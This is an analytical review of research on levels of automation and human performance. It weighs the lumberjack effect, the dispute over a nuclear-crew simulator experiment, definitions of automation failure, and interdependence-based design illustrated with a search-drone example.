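In the groups using the first, second and third aids, 43, 50 and 36 per cent of students respectively accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. The differences between these groups were not significant. In the manual group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. An aid that only analysed information and left every action to the student was enough to mislead many of them. The result depended much more on whether students had an aid than on how much the aid automated.

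Of the 18 students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but they spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. Manzey and colleagues compare this with looking at something without seeing it, and suggest that others may have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway. Requiring people to open the right screens before they approve an action would not have helped these 11.

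The degree of automation did affect checking in one respect. Some faults were so complex that students had to intervene in the system as well as read its values to confirm a diagnosis, and those with the third aid more often skipped the intervention.

Other experiments gave conflicting results on whether more automation makes wrong advice more dangerous. As Manzey and colleagues recount, Rovira and colleagues found in 2007 that wrong advice did the most damage to military command decisions when the aid recommended a single best option. A study of pilots given advice about aircraft icing also found that wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended actions. But in a 2002 experiment on an earlier version of the life-support task, people recovered better from a complete failure if their aid had acted by itself unless they vetoed it, and they had spent more time checking its diagnoses.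 Only the veto condition had a fixed time window, though, so it is hard to know whether the level or the timing made the difference.

Training may matter as much as the aid. In earlier experiments on the same task, people checked a diagnosis more carefully if they had seen the aid fail during practice. None of the 18 pooled experiments included this kind of training, so the drawbacks that the meta-analysis found are for people who had mostly seen the automation work. Most of these people were students.

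### The case against a middle level

The 2014 team argued that each increase in automation seems to bring both better routine performance and a greater risk after a failure, so there is no level below which the benefits come without added risk. They therefore rejected the simple rule that a middle level of automation is best, which Endsley and Kiris's result had encouraged. A designer has to decide whether routine performance or the risk after a failure matters more. If taking over by hand is a serious concern, the team advised leaving people at least some part in selecting actions and carrying them out.

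This goes further than their method allows. A negative tau can come from a steady decline or a sudden one, so averaging tau values can't show that every step adds to the risk. A middle level would be best if the risk stayed flat for several steps and then rose sharply, while most of the benefit came early. The team drew such a curve when they set out the hypothesis, and marked the point just before the drop as the best choice.

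In the 2012 experiment, students with the second aid showed no more difficulty in returning to manual work than students with the first. That doesn't quite justify choosing the middle level, because the second aid was also hardly better than the first while it worked. The experiment did show a trade-off, but only at the step to the third aid, which brought both most of the further benefit and the greater difficulty in returning to manual work.

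The team acknowledged that, with few studies and only ranks to work with, they could not say whether the trade-off was steady or sudden. They also acknowledged that treating every non-significant difference as a tie may have hidden real effects. They looked at whether the size of the trade-off depended on factors including participants' experience, the number of simultaneous tasks, and how clearly the display showed what the automation was doing. None seemed to matter, but with so few studies the team was reluctant to conclude that good displays do not help.

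Ranks also give too little information for choosing a level of automation. That choice depends on how much the automation gains in normal use, how often it fails, and how bad each failure is. Suppose an aid saves ten seconds on each of 1,000 faults and fails once. If the failure adds an hour, the aid still saves nearly two hours overall. But if the failure destroys the capsule, no amount of saved time makes up for it. The average taus of .51 and −.34 would be the same in both cases, because they don't measure time saved, failure rate or damage.

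### Later experiments and reviews

*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* is probably the published version of a study that the 2014 team had already included while it was in preparation, so it should not count as independent support. In the experiment, 36 people controlled a simulated robotic arm with automation that recommended camera views and helped steer the arm. As the automation moved to later stages, performance improved and workload fell, but the consequences were severe when the automation failed. The paper's conclusion also differs from the 2014 team's. It recommends a medium stage of automation, as enough help for routine work without the risk of a catastrophe.

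Newer meta-analyses address related questions. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. The studies compared manual driving with SAE level 2, at which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver has to keep watching. With the automation on, drivers looked away from the road more often and did more things unrelated to driving, such as using a phone. Their mental workload did not differ significantly.

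These findings support part of the usual account of how people fall out of the loop, since drivers' attention did wander, but they give no support to the idea that workload drops first. Supervising a car may take as much effort as driving it, or drivers may fill the spare capacity with something else. Vasta and Biondi compared one level of automation with manual driving, so their review can't show whether further automation makes matters worse. They also excluded studies that looked only at drivers taking back control.

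Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reviewed 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during the task. For example, the machine may take on more when the person is overloaded and hand work back later. Johnson reports that task performance improved moderately, by about 0.35 standard deviations, and that a mixed group of safety measures, including situation awareness and recovery from failures, improved by about 0.30. Workload fell by about 0.50.

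If these figures hold up, the trade-off may depend partly on keeping the automation at one level throughout. Johnson repeats the 2014 finding and suggests that adaptive automation reduces the trade-off. But the review pools comparisons of adaptive automation with fixed automation and with manual work, so an improvement may come from the adapting or from having automation at all. The figures are approximate, and the paper gives too little detail about the individual studies to check them. Only two of the 35 studies tested how well participants could do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

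## Whether the findings hold for experts in realistic work

Most of the pooled experiments used students with little training in the task. Nuclear operators and air traffic controllers train for years, often work in teams, and know how their equipment behaves, so automation might affect them differently. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, made this argument in 2018 in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They noted that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. They then published a test with nuclear operators, which other researchers have disputed ever since.

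### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020; online 2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with data from a 2002 experiment. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, a replica of a control room connected to a model of the whole plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from 2018, describes Jamieson and Skraaning's reanalysis of experiments, including this one, that colleagues had run for the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme based in Norway.

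The automation was a computerised procedure, software that guides operators through the steps of a task and can take over some of the work. Each crew used it at four levels, one manual and three with increasing automation, and worked through a different variant of the same scenario at each level.

A scenario began with about half an hour of routine testing. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves in the plant's pressure relief system and checked that every relief valve closed again. One pilot valve failed, which left its relief valve stuck open. The crew could deal with this by closing a block valve. A disturbance followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall, during which the stuck valve could cause a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, the pressure relief system activated again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve once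 more.

The software did not break down, but it could not go on to its next step while the valve was open, so the crew had to sort out the problem.

| Measure | What the lumberjack effect predicts as automation increases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and quality of fault handling | Worse | No reliable difference |
| Situation awareness | Worse | Better |
| Workload | Lower | No reliable difference |
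| Operators' ratings of their cooperation with the automation | Disputed | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | Disputed | Worse |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

### Awareness, opinions and a missing comparison

Wickens soon replied with Onnasch and two other colleagues; two of the three had worked with him on the meta-analysis. Their paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections: the automation had not failed, the measure of situation awareness was unsuitable, Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own ratings, eight crews might be too few, and nobody had measured routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept to their conclusion. In 2024, Endsley rejected the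 objection that the automation had not failed but largely agreed with the other four.

The researchers measured situation awareness with a questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been to what happened, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts on the plant. Wickens and colleagues object that the questionnaire partly measures general knowledge of the plant, because an operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that operators may already have worked out what had gone wrong by the time they filled it in, so it would miss any delay in noticing.

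Jamieson and Skraaning reply that no measure of situation awareness has been validated enough for process control. They also say the stuck valve caused trouble throughout the scenario, so operators were not recalling one isolated event. They call the objection inconsistent because the 2014 team had accepted very indirect measures of situation awareness. That last point is fair, since the team had counted following wrong advice as a loss of awareness.

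Jamieson and Skraaning's positive case for the questionnaire is weaker. They describe it as a cheaper successor to an eye-tracking method that measured whether operators looked at the important parts of their displays. In two studies, the eye-tracking scores had correlations of about −.5 with scores from a method that pauses the simulation to ask questions. They do not explain the minus sign. In any case, the correlations support the eye tracking, not the questionnaire that replaced it.

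The improvement in awareness is also less certain than its published p-value of .01 suggests. That value appears to come from a test for a steady rise across the four levels, while the slides give .05 for the general test of whether the levels differed at all. The numbers in the general test imply about 22 raters, so the analysis seems to have counted most of the 24 operators separately. But three people who have just worked through the same emergency in the same room will probably give similar answers, so their ratings are weaker evidence than three independent ratings would be.

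Endsley's own statistical objection is that the confidence intervals for the four levels overlap. Jamieson and Skraaning are right to reject it. Those intervals include differences between operators, which drop out when a researcher compares each operator's results across levels.

The operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect much better. After setting aside differences between operators, the level of automation accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in ratings of cooperation and about 20 per cent of the variation in ratings of out-of-the-loop problems. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the model makes no prediction about either rating. Operators might also have disliked the automation because it was new to them, or given the answers the experimenters seemed to want.

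These are good reasons for caution, but they apply equally to self-rated workload, which the model makes predictions about. The psychologist Shayne Loft, who commented on the dispute in 2024, gives the operators' opinions more weight. Experts adjust how they work to keep their workload manageable, and may sense that they are close to their limit before their performance drops. On that reading, the ratings are a sign that performance could drop in a harder scenario than the one the crews faced.

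The lack of a measure of routine performance matters less than it first appears, because the claim that people cope worse with failures under more automation can be tested by watching them handle failures. But such a measure would have shown whether the four levels differed enough to affect the crews' work. If the most automated version hardly changed what the crews did, there is no reason to expect it to change how they handled a stuck valve.

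A companion experiment in a French simulator provides a little more evidence. It compared three levels of procedure automation, and people did routine work more efficiently with the automated procedures. Their handling of failures, awareness and workload did not change. However, the reported statistics imply only six participants, and the slides are inconsistent about who they were. One slide lists them as licensed operators, but another describes most of them as engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedure.

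### How large an effect eight crews could detect

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Which is more likely depends on the experiment's power, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80 per cent.

A researcher comparing two levels subtracts each crew's score at one level from its score at the other, which gives eight differences. With the usual significance threshold of .05, these give 80 per cent power only if their average is at least about 1.15 times their standard deviation. Testing for a steady trend across all four levels would increase power only slightly.

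Suppose the change in response time from manual work to full automation varied between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The experiment would reliably detect an average delay only if it were about 70 seconds or longer. It would detect a 30-second delay, which could matter in a reactor, only about one time in four. If the measured average change were zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 50 seconds faster to 50 seconds slower.

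Jamieson and Skraaning concede that the power may have been somewhat low. They rightly object to calculating power from an experiment's own results, but the objection does not apply to the calculation above, which uses only the number of crews. Their better answer is a reanalysis that added data from two more scenarios. They put its power at .94 and again found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70).

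These p-values are far from significant, but a power of .94 means little without the effect size it refers to. Jamieson and Skraaning give none when they cite the reanalysis against Endsley. If the extra scenarios came from the same crews, they would average out some of the noise in each crew's performance but would not make the crews more typical of operators elsewhere.

Repetition could also have hidden an effect. Endsley points out that crews probably expected another fault after the first scenario. The stuck valve occurred three times in each scenario, so a crew could have met it up to a dozen times. Loft notes that people often miss the first failure of an automated system and catch later ones more easily, and real operators may go years without seeing one.

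Jamieson and Skraaning randomised the order of the levels, which prevents a systematic bias towards any of them, but eight crews can cover at most a third of the 24 possible orders of four levels. They also reply that the crews did not simply learn the answer, since some never discovered the trick with the block valve and some that had used it were slow to use it again. This inconsistency weakens Endsley's argument about expectation but strengthens the one about statistical power, because it makes a difference between levels harder to detect. Jamieson and Skraaning's own slides list variation between the scenarios as a possible reason for the null result.

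### The older studies with professionals

The critics also rely on the four pooled experiments that used people other than students. Two had participants doing their own jobs. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft, and Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots in a full simulator. The other two used military personnel. In Calhoun and colleagues' experiment (2009), six people planned routes for drones, which was not their speciality. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment (2007), three people at each level of automation supervised several drones in an imagined future mission.

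Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that Calhoun's participants were working outside their expertise. After asking Cummings, they describe hers as having some relevant expertise. They still list both experiments as evidence about complex work. Endsley calls the participants in both experiments inexperienced. If an expert is someone doing a familiar job, the only evidence about experts comes from the controllers, the pilots and the eight nuclear crews.

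The four older experiments look different from the rest of the meta-analysis. Their tau values for routine performance are −.816, 0, 0 and 1, which average about .05. The other 12 must average about .66 to produce the published figure of .51. Automation therefore seems to help students and make no difference to professionals.

But small experiments produce many non-significant differences, and the 2014 team treated all of these as ties. An experiment with three people per level will often get a tau of 0 even when the levels really do differ. Experiments with professionals tend to be small because professionals are expensive and hard to recruit. The comparison therefore can't show whether experts respond differently or whether researchers tested too few of them.

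Endsley re-examines the results and finds that they tend towards the lumberjack effect. Calhoun's participants were slower at higher levels when the automation was unreliable (p = .16). Cummings and Mitchell's participants did worse when the automation acted unless they objected (p = .07), particularly when they had to replan often. The air traffic controllers did better with the aid than without it when it worked (p = .01), and tended to do worse with it when it was unreliable (p = .14). The unreliable condition always came last, so practice should have helped them in it.

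None of the three unfavourable results is significant alone. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values from separate experiments, gives about .04 for the three together. That should not settle anything, because Endsley chose from a short list her opponents had drawn up, and the experiments measured different things. Cummings and Mitchell's result, for instance, concerns busy periods rather than automation failure, and without it the combined value is about .11. Still, it would be wrong to cite these experiments as evidence that the effect is absent.

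Some of the clearest evidence from professionals comes from pilots, but the critics' table leaves it out. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, mentioned earlier, wrong advice did more harm if it recommended actions. The table includes only the benefit to routine performance, because the meta-analysis had no category for an aid that keeps running but gives wrong advice. The experiment with controllers is the only one of the four with a value for return-to-manual performance. Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning were quicker to find faults in studies that supported the effect than in studies that did not.

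Two other Halden studies in the Jamieson and Skraaning slides show why better evidence is scarce. In one, run in 2009, operators supervised automation that took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the records for signs that crews had fallen out of the loop, and process experts examined 17 likely cases. The pair concluded that the expected loss of performance did not occur, but they describe only one level of automation, a high one, so the study offers no comparison with a lower level.

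The other study, from 1998, used six realistic scenarios that plant experts had sorted into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting by counting how many automatic devices were active in each scenario, for how long, and how often operators took over from them manually. Almost any scenario could be rated high or low, depending on the formula. In a real plant, the amount of automation changes with the task, so an experimenter who varies one without the other makes the work less realistic. The nuclear experiment avoided this problem by automating only the procedure, but its result applies only to procedures, not to plants as a whole.

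### What counts as a failure of automation

Wickens and colleagues expected a test in which the computerised procedure failed, by shutting down or recommending a wrong step. In the nuclear experiment, a valve failed but the procedure software worked as designed. They argue that working software may well help a crew manage a broken valve, so it is not surprising that more automation did no harm.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied at length in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that researchers have defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly. A narrow definition covers only faults in the automation itself, which leaves out some of the accidents that make people worry about automation. In 2009, for example, a faulty altimeter on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle cut engine power during the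 approach. The throttle worked as designed, but on a false reading.

Defining failure broadly, as any unexpected behaviour by automation, makes it hard for researchers to say what they have tested. Skraaning and Jamieson attribute such a definition to a 2017 article by Sebok and Wickens, who both signed the objection about the valve. Under Sebok and Wickens's own definition, a procedure that stops halfway would seem to count as a failure.

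Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification instead:

| Category | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | One part of the automation breaks or has a fault | Loss of power, programming error |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works badly with the systems around it | False sensor data, automation that masks a broken component |
| Human–automation interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people who use it | Hidden modes, misleading advice |
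| Human and organisational slips or misconceptions | People use the automation wrongly or don't understand it | Switching it off by accident, poor training |

The stuck valve fits best as a systemic failure. Endsley rejects that objection because she accepts the valve as representative of many real failures, as do some of the other specialists who commented on the classification. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) argue that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them, and see any loss of that help as a failure of the automation. A crew whose procedure has stopped has lost that help, whether the cause is a valve or a software fault.

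Others doubted the categories. Loft saw no clear line between an elementary fault that produces wrong output and a breakdown in which the automation gives misleading support. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that they had sorted failures by how they arise, not by their effect on the operator. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wanted to look at failures within a whole system of people and machines.

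Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that progress depends on a classification, though she thinks a list of failures could help people who test new systems. She also worries about blame after an accident, because the phrase "automation failure" draws attention to the developers and "human performance challenges" draws it to the operators, but neither draws it to an organisation that knew about the problem. Skraaning and Jamieson changed some of their wording in response.

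The classification did show how little the failures vary in one large body of research. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and used the categories to sort 93 failure events. They placed 82 under interaction breakdowns, mostly cases in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Drivers took over after what could have been an elementary failure in 22 events, and since these totals add up to more than 93, some events must have been counted twice. Only two studies used a systemic failure, which supports Skraaning and Jamieson's complaint that experiments neglect such failures. Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledged that the review also corrects their belief that experimenters rely almost entirely on a sudden, unexplained loss of the automation.

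Endsley asks whether the 13 kinds of failure in the original classification matter to the operator, and she sees no evidence that people respond differently to each. If they don't, the categories may help engineers find faults but don't help predict human performance. Skraaning and Jamieson concede that they have no such evidence yet, but say they are running simulator experiments to find out whether systemic failures are particularly difficult for operators.

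The findings may differ for experts in realistic work. Loft points out that most experiments make automation fail at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. In the aviation and defence work he has observed, reliability depends on the circumstances, and experienced people learn when to distrust the automation. For example, an expert may be ready for a false sensor reading in icing conditions, which makes it a different problem from a random fault.

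But Jamieson and Skraaning's null result contradicts the earlier experiments only if a stuck valve is comparable with the failures in those experiments. If systemic failures affect people differently from elementary ones, their experiment with nuclear crews tested something new, and the earlier results for elementary failures may still hold for experts. Jamieson and Skraaning can answer that the lumberjack model predicts harm from failures of every kind. That is a good argument against the model as its proponents state it, but not against a narrower version that covers only elementary failures.

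### Accident reports as evidence

As well as experiments, Endsley uses 26 accidents and incidents involving automated aircraft, described in Gawron's *Automation in Aviation*. She sorted them by the problem the crew had, and found that crews had lost situation awareness or were out of the loop in 58 per cent of cases, were confused about what the automation was doing in 27 per cent, and had difficulty directing it in 36 per cent. Some cases had more than one problem. In 61 per cent, automation with complicated logic had behaved in a way that was unexpected or did not suit the situation.

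These crews were professionals flying real aircraft, so the cases show that experts can fall out of the loop, which Jamieson and Skraaning do not deny. The lumberjack effect is the claim that such trouble gets worse as the degree of automation rises. A collection of accidents cannot show this because it leaves out the flights on which nothing went wrong.

To use accidents as evidence for the effect, a researcher would need to know how many flights were made with highly automated cockpits and with simpler ones, and how often the automation failed on them. Suppose a fleet of each kind had ten accidents in which the crew lost track of the situation. If the highly automated fleet made ten million flights and the other made one million, the highly automated fleet had a tenth of the accident rate. The 20 accident reports would look the same if the numbers of flights were reversed. Even with the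 flight and failure counts, the fleets might differ in their routes, training or age of aircraft, which could also affect their accident rates.

Accident reports are better evidence about how failures unfold. Skraaning and Jamieson use them to show that wrong inputs and hidden modes cause trouble in practice. The reports also show which situations experimenters should recreate. Endsley's sorting, though, depends on her judgement of what each crew had misunderstood, and investigators who know that a flight ended badly may be quicker to find a loss of awareness than if the crew had recovered.

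### What would refute the lumberjack effect

Endsley's broadest argument is that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, meaning only that out-of-the-loop problems become more likely as automation increases. She accuses Skraaning and Jamieson of treating it as deterministic, so that a few contrary results would be enough to discredit it. Jamieson and Skraaning put the burden of proof on whoever makes the prediction.

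A probabilistic claim can be true despite null results, especially from small experiments. Suppose that more automation worsens fault handling by half a standard deviation. An experiment with eight crews would still give a null result about 77 per cent of the time. If there were no effect, it would give one about 95 per cent of the time. These figures are so close that a null result hardly helps to show whether the effect exists. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should still think the effect about 45 per cent likely after a null result.

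If more automation worsened fault handling by 1.5 standard deviations, a large effect, the nuclear experiment would miss it only about 5 per cent of the time. A null result would therefore lower the probability of such an effect from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. This makes the experiment decent evidence against a drastic decline in fault handling in this kind of work, but poor evidence against a moderate one. Loft recommends this reasoning, called Bayesian statistics, because it can measure support for the absence of an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning see its appeal but worry that the starting probabilities are subjective.

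To refute a probabilistic claim, researchers have to say in advance how large a decline would matter, and then test enough people to rule out a decline that large. If the threshold is half a standard deviation and the true effect is zero, a study would need about 27 crews to have an 80 per cent chance of doing so. The nuclear experiment had less than a third of that number. A study would need about as many crews to have a good chance of confirming a real decline of that size.

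In addition to the sample size problem, Endsley lists conditions that could have prevented the effect in the nuclear experiment. The crews were following a checklist, whereas earlier studies found more harm in continuous control and in tasks that people can queue in advance. The display may have made the automation's behaviour unusually clear. She also thinks the crews had no other tasks to attend to, which Jamieson and Skraaning flatly deny.

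Such conditions are plausible, and a probabilistic claim can have them. They become a problem when a proponent names them after seeing the result. Endsley writes, for example, that better situation awareness under high automation would be "somewhat consistent" with the lumberjack effect when people have only one task, because automation frees them to look around. The 2014 team had predicted the opposite, and if both outcomes fit the effect, situation awareness can no longer be used to test it.

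Endsley's version can be tested because it specifies when awareness should rise with automation (when operators have one task) and when it should fall (when they have several). If Jamieson and Skraaning are right that their crews were dealing with several problems at once, the questionnaire results count against her version, to the extent that the questionnaire measures awareness.

Her conditions also bring her closer to her opponents than either side admits. If the effect is weak for experts who follow a procedure with a clear display, it is weak for much control-room work. Jamieson and Skraaning advised caution in applying results from simple tasks to complex ones. Wickens and colleagues agree that whether the effect applies to complex work is an open issue. They reject only the stronger claim that it has nothing to offer designers.

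The evidence an engineer needs depends on the decision. Limiting automation because of the lumberjack effect gives up a real benefit, so it requires evidence that experts would cope worse without the limit. Eight crews showed no decline in the nuclear experiment, but that is too small a sample to justify cutting training in manual control.

One simulator facility is unlikely to recruit 27 licensed crews, but several could share the work. Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, has already reported two experiments on levels of automation for advanced reactors. To combine such experiments, the laboratories would have to agree on what counts as a failure, how to measure situation awareness, and which conditions should make the effect stronger.

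## Whether levels misdescribe how people and machines work together

More experiments could settle whether a system's level predicts performance, but they would not satisfy critics who think that levels misrepresent the work. These critics reject the idea that a task divides into pieces, and that a designer can give one piece to a machine without changing the rest.

They trace the idea to Fitts's 1951 lists of what people and machines each do better. Other researchers later nicknamed these the MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at", as Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker recount in *The ironies of human factors* (2025). Hollnagel and Dekker think the comparison influenced the whole field by encouraging engineers to make people perform more like reliable machines.

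Fitts knew that a list was not enough. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that he called for a research programme to measure how well people and machines do each kind of work. In 1985, Price still found a "general weakness of applicability" in methods of function allocation, which required large amounts of data on human performance, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. A level is subtler than a list, since it can split a single decision between a person and a machine, but it still specifies who does what.

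### The work that automation adds

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that how to divide tasks between people and machines is the wrong question. Dividing tasks assumes that a machine can take over part of a person's work and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, automation changes the rest too, because people have to adapt their skills and routines to the machine. Refining the lists of who does what won't help with that, so they propose a different question about people and automation: "How do we make them get along together?"

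Lisanne Bainbridge made an earlier version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator that it was meant to eliminate. The usual approach leaves the operator responsible for handling abnormal conditions, which is the hardest part of the job.

Driving shows how the extra work arises. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues list a driver's jobs at each SAE level in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (2018). Without automation, the driver has five: controlling speed, steering, watching the surroundings, watching how the car performs and responding in an emergency. At level 2, the car takes over speed and steering, but the driver must also watch the automation, respond to its messages and decide whether conditions suit it, which makes six jobs. The jobs aren't equally demanding,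 so the count alone proves little. But it fits Vasta and Biondi's finding that drivers' mental workload was not significantly different at level 2.

The SAE definition of level 2 is arguably wrong, not just incomplete. It makes the car responsible for steering and braking, and the driver responsible for responding to objects and events. But a driver responds to a child in the road by steering or braking, so the two jobs overlap. Seppelt and colleagues add that drivers who no longer control the car from moment to moment become less engaged in watching the road, which they are still supposed to do.

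Johnson and colleagues quote a prediction by Sheridan and Verplank, who devised the original ten levels, that as computers replaced some human functions, "greater need and demand will be placed upon other human functions". Both sides therefore agree that automation changes the work left to people. Dekker and Woods need the stronger claim that allocating tasks cannot lead to good coordination, which doesn't follow from that point. Engineers can assign the tasks, study the new work that results and then change the assignment. Dekker and Woods's argument is strongest against a designer who picks a level without studying and revising the result.

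### Is situation awareness a folk model?

Dekker went on to criticise the concepts that researchers use to explain the effects of automation. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), he and Hollnagel argued that human factors is prone to folk models, everyday explanations that pass for scientific ones. Their main example is complacency. Suppose an operator misses a fault that an automated system failed to report, and an investigator says she was complacent. Dekker and Hollnagel make three complaints about explanations of this kind:

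- They replace one label with another, when a researcher should break the idea down into things that can be measured, such as how often she checked a gauge.
- Nothing could show them to be false.
- People soon apply them to situations that they were never meant to cover.

Dekker and Hollnagel advised researchers to put less weight on inferred states of mind and more on what people do. Their criticism extends to situation awareness, so it could undermine the usual explanation of why more automation should make failures worse. It doesn't affect the levels as a description of who does what, since no level mentions awareness.

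Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who had written the 2000 paper on stages and levels, replied in 2008. They defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They wrote that many experiments supported these concepts and that researchers could measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings. They also argued that the concepts were distinct from performance and that evidence could count against them. The three also complained that the critics had caricatured their framework as "abracadabra" and made factual and conceptual errors in describing it.

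*Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a defence of the field, calls the 2004 critique "thoroughly debunked" by the 2008 reply. Dekker evidently disagrees. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), he repeats an older charge of circularity by the psychologist John Flach. A researcher may blame an operator's loss of awareness on complacency when the only evidence of complacency is that loss of awareness. Dekker does not think that defining each concept by how researchers measure it solves the problem, because definitions can be consistent with one another without describing anything real.

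"Thoroughly debunked" is too strong, but the critics also overstated their case. The reasoning is circular when researchers infer a loss of awareness from the same mistake it is meant to explain. The 2014 meta-analysis came close to this by counting people who followed wrong advice as having lost awareness. Stopping a simulation to ask participants questions avoids the problem, because their answers can contradict what the researchers expect. Endsley and Kaber's experiment, for example, found the opposite of Endsley and Kiris's.

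*Human factors and ergonomics* also disputes a claim by Bakdash and colleagues that measures of situation awareness correlate poorly with performance. If Bakdash and colleagues are right, the low correlation would support the 2008 reply by suggesting that awareness is distinct from performance, but weaken it by making awareness less useful for predicting performance.

Researchers could drop the concept and still test most of the lumberjack effect. They could measure how long an operator takes to bring a pressure back within its limits after the automation stops, which is the kind of measure Dekker and Hollnagel prefer.

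### What each party needs from the other

Dekker and Woods asked how to make people and machines get along. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a design method for this, called interdependence analysis. Interdependence here means the relationships that people and machines rely on to do a task jointly. Some of these are required, because one party cannot do its part without the other. Others are optional, because a party could manage alone but does better with help, such as a warning or the news that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues believe that great teams differ from good ones in how they handle the optional kind, though they present this as an impression rather than a measured result.

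Dekker and Woods argue that automation can create a new need in meeting an existing one. Similarly, a guide dog helps a blind person find the way, but the person then needs a means of telling the dog where to go.

For people and machines to support each other, the analysis sets three requirements, which apply in both directions:

- Each party must be observable, so that the other can find out its condition and what information it has about the task and the surroundings.
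- Each must be predictable enough for the other to rely on its actions when planning.
- Each must be directable, so that the other can influence what it does, by an order, a suggestion or a timely warning.

The group's 2011 paper applies this to a computer that draws up options when a person asks and selects one when the person asks again. If a designer removes the second request, the computer becomes more autonomous and the person has one less thing to do. But the person can no longer influence the selection before it happens and, in the version Johnson and colleagues describe, no longer sees the options. A higher level number would reflect the change in autonomy but not these losses.

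In the same paper, Johnson and colleagues found a gap in the 1978 table. At level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", so the person must be watching while the computer works and have some way to stop it, but the table's list of functions contains no stop function. They suggest this is because the table treats joint work as a sequence of separate steps, when much of it happens at the same time.

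### Two search drones at the same level

In an invented example, an operator and a drone search hilly ground for a missing hiker. The analyst first breaks the task into steps and lists what each step requires. For each step, the analyst then asks whether the drone could do it alone and what the operator could add.

| Step | Can the drone do it alone? | What could the operator add? | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
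| Choose the next strip of ground | Usually, but it has no witness reports | The place where a witness saw the hiker | Optional; makes the choice more reliable |
| Fly along the strip | Yes | Nothing, because the radio link is too slow | None |
| Recognise a person in the video | Not reliably; it mistakes rocks for people | A second look at doubtful images | Optional; makes recognition more reliable |
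| Guide rescuers to the hiker | Only partly; it can give a position but not a safe route on foot | A route, from knowledge of the area | Required |

A full analysis would include a second version in which the operator does each step and the drone helps, for instance by warning that a chosen strip is beyond its battery range.

The designer next decides which relationships to support. For the operator to help with doubtful images, the drone must show her the image (observability), reliably ask before it moves on (predictability), and change its search according to her answer (directability). Johnson and colleagues derive the same three requirements from a robot that Terry Fong described in 2001. When the robot could not tell whether an obstacle was passable, it sent the operator a picture and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, it decided for itself.

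Two versions of the search drone have identical cameras, recognition software and flight controls. In both, the drone proposes a strip and flies it once the operator approves.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator can see | The proposed strip and the live video | The same, plus a map of how clearly the camera saw each patch of ground |
| What she can predict | That the drone will fly the approved strip | The same, plus the next three strips and the time it must return to recharge |
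| How she can redirect it | Reject the strip and wait for another | The same, or mark a place for it to search |
| What the drone receives from her | Yes or no | Yes, no and the marked places |

Suppose the drone flies over a dense pine wood, where the camera captures little but branches. The software records the wood as searched because the drone flew over it. In Design A, the operator keeps approving new strips and may never learn that the hiker could be under the trees. In Design B, the map shows the wood as poorly seen, and she can send the drone back at a lower height.

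On the 2000 list, both designs are at level 5 for selecting a strip. Rating the four stages separately doesn't distinguish them either, since the machine does the same share of the work at each stage in both designs. Endsley and Kaber's finer scale would capture part of the difference, because it records who generates the options, and in Design B the operator can generate some of her own by marking a place. But it has no entry for the map of poorly seen ground that would prompt her to mark one.

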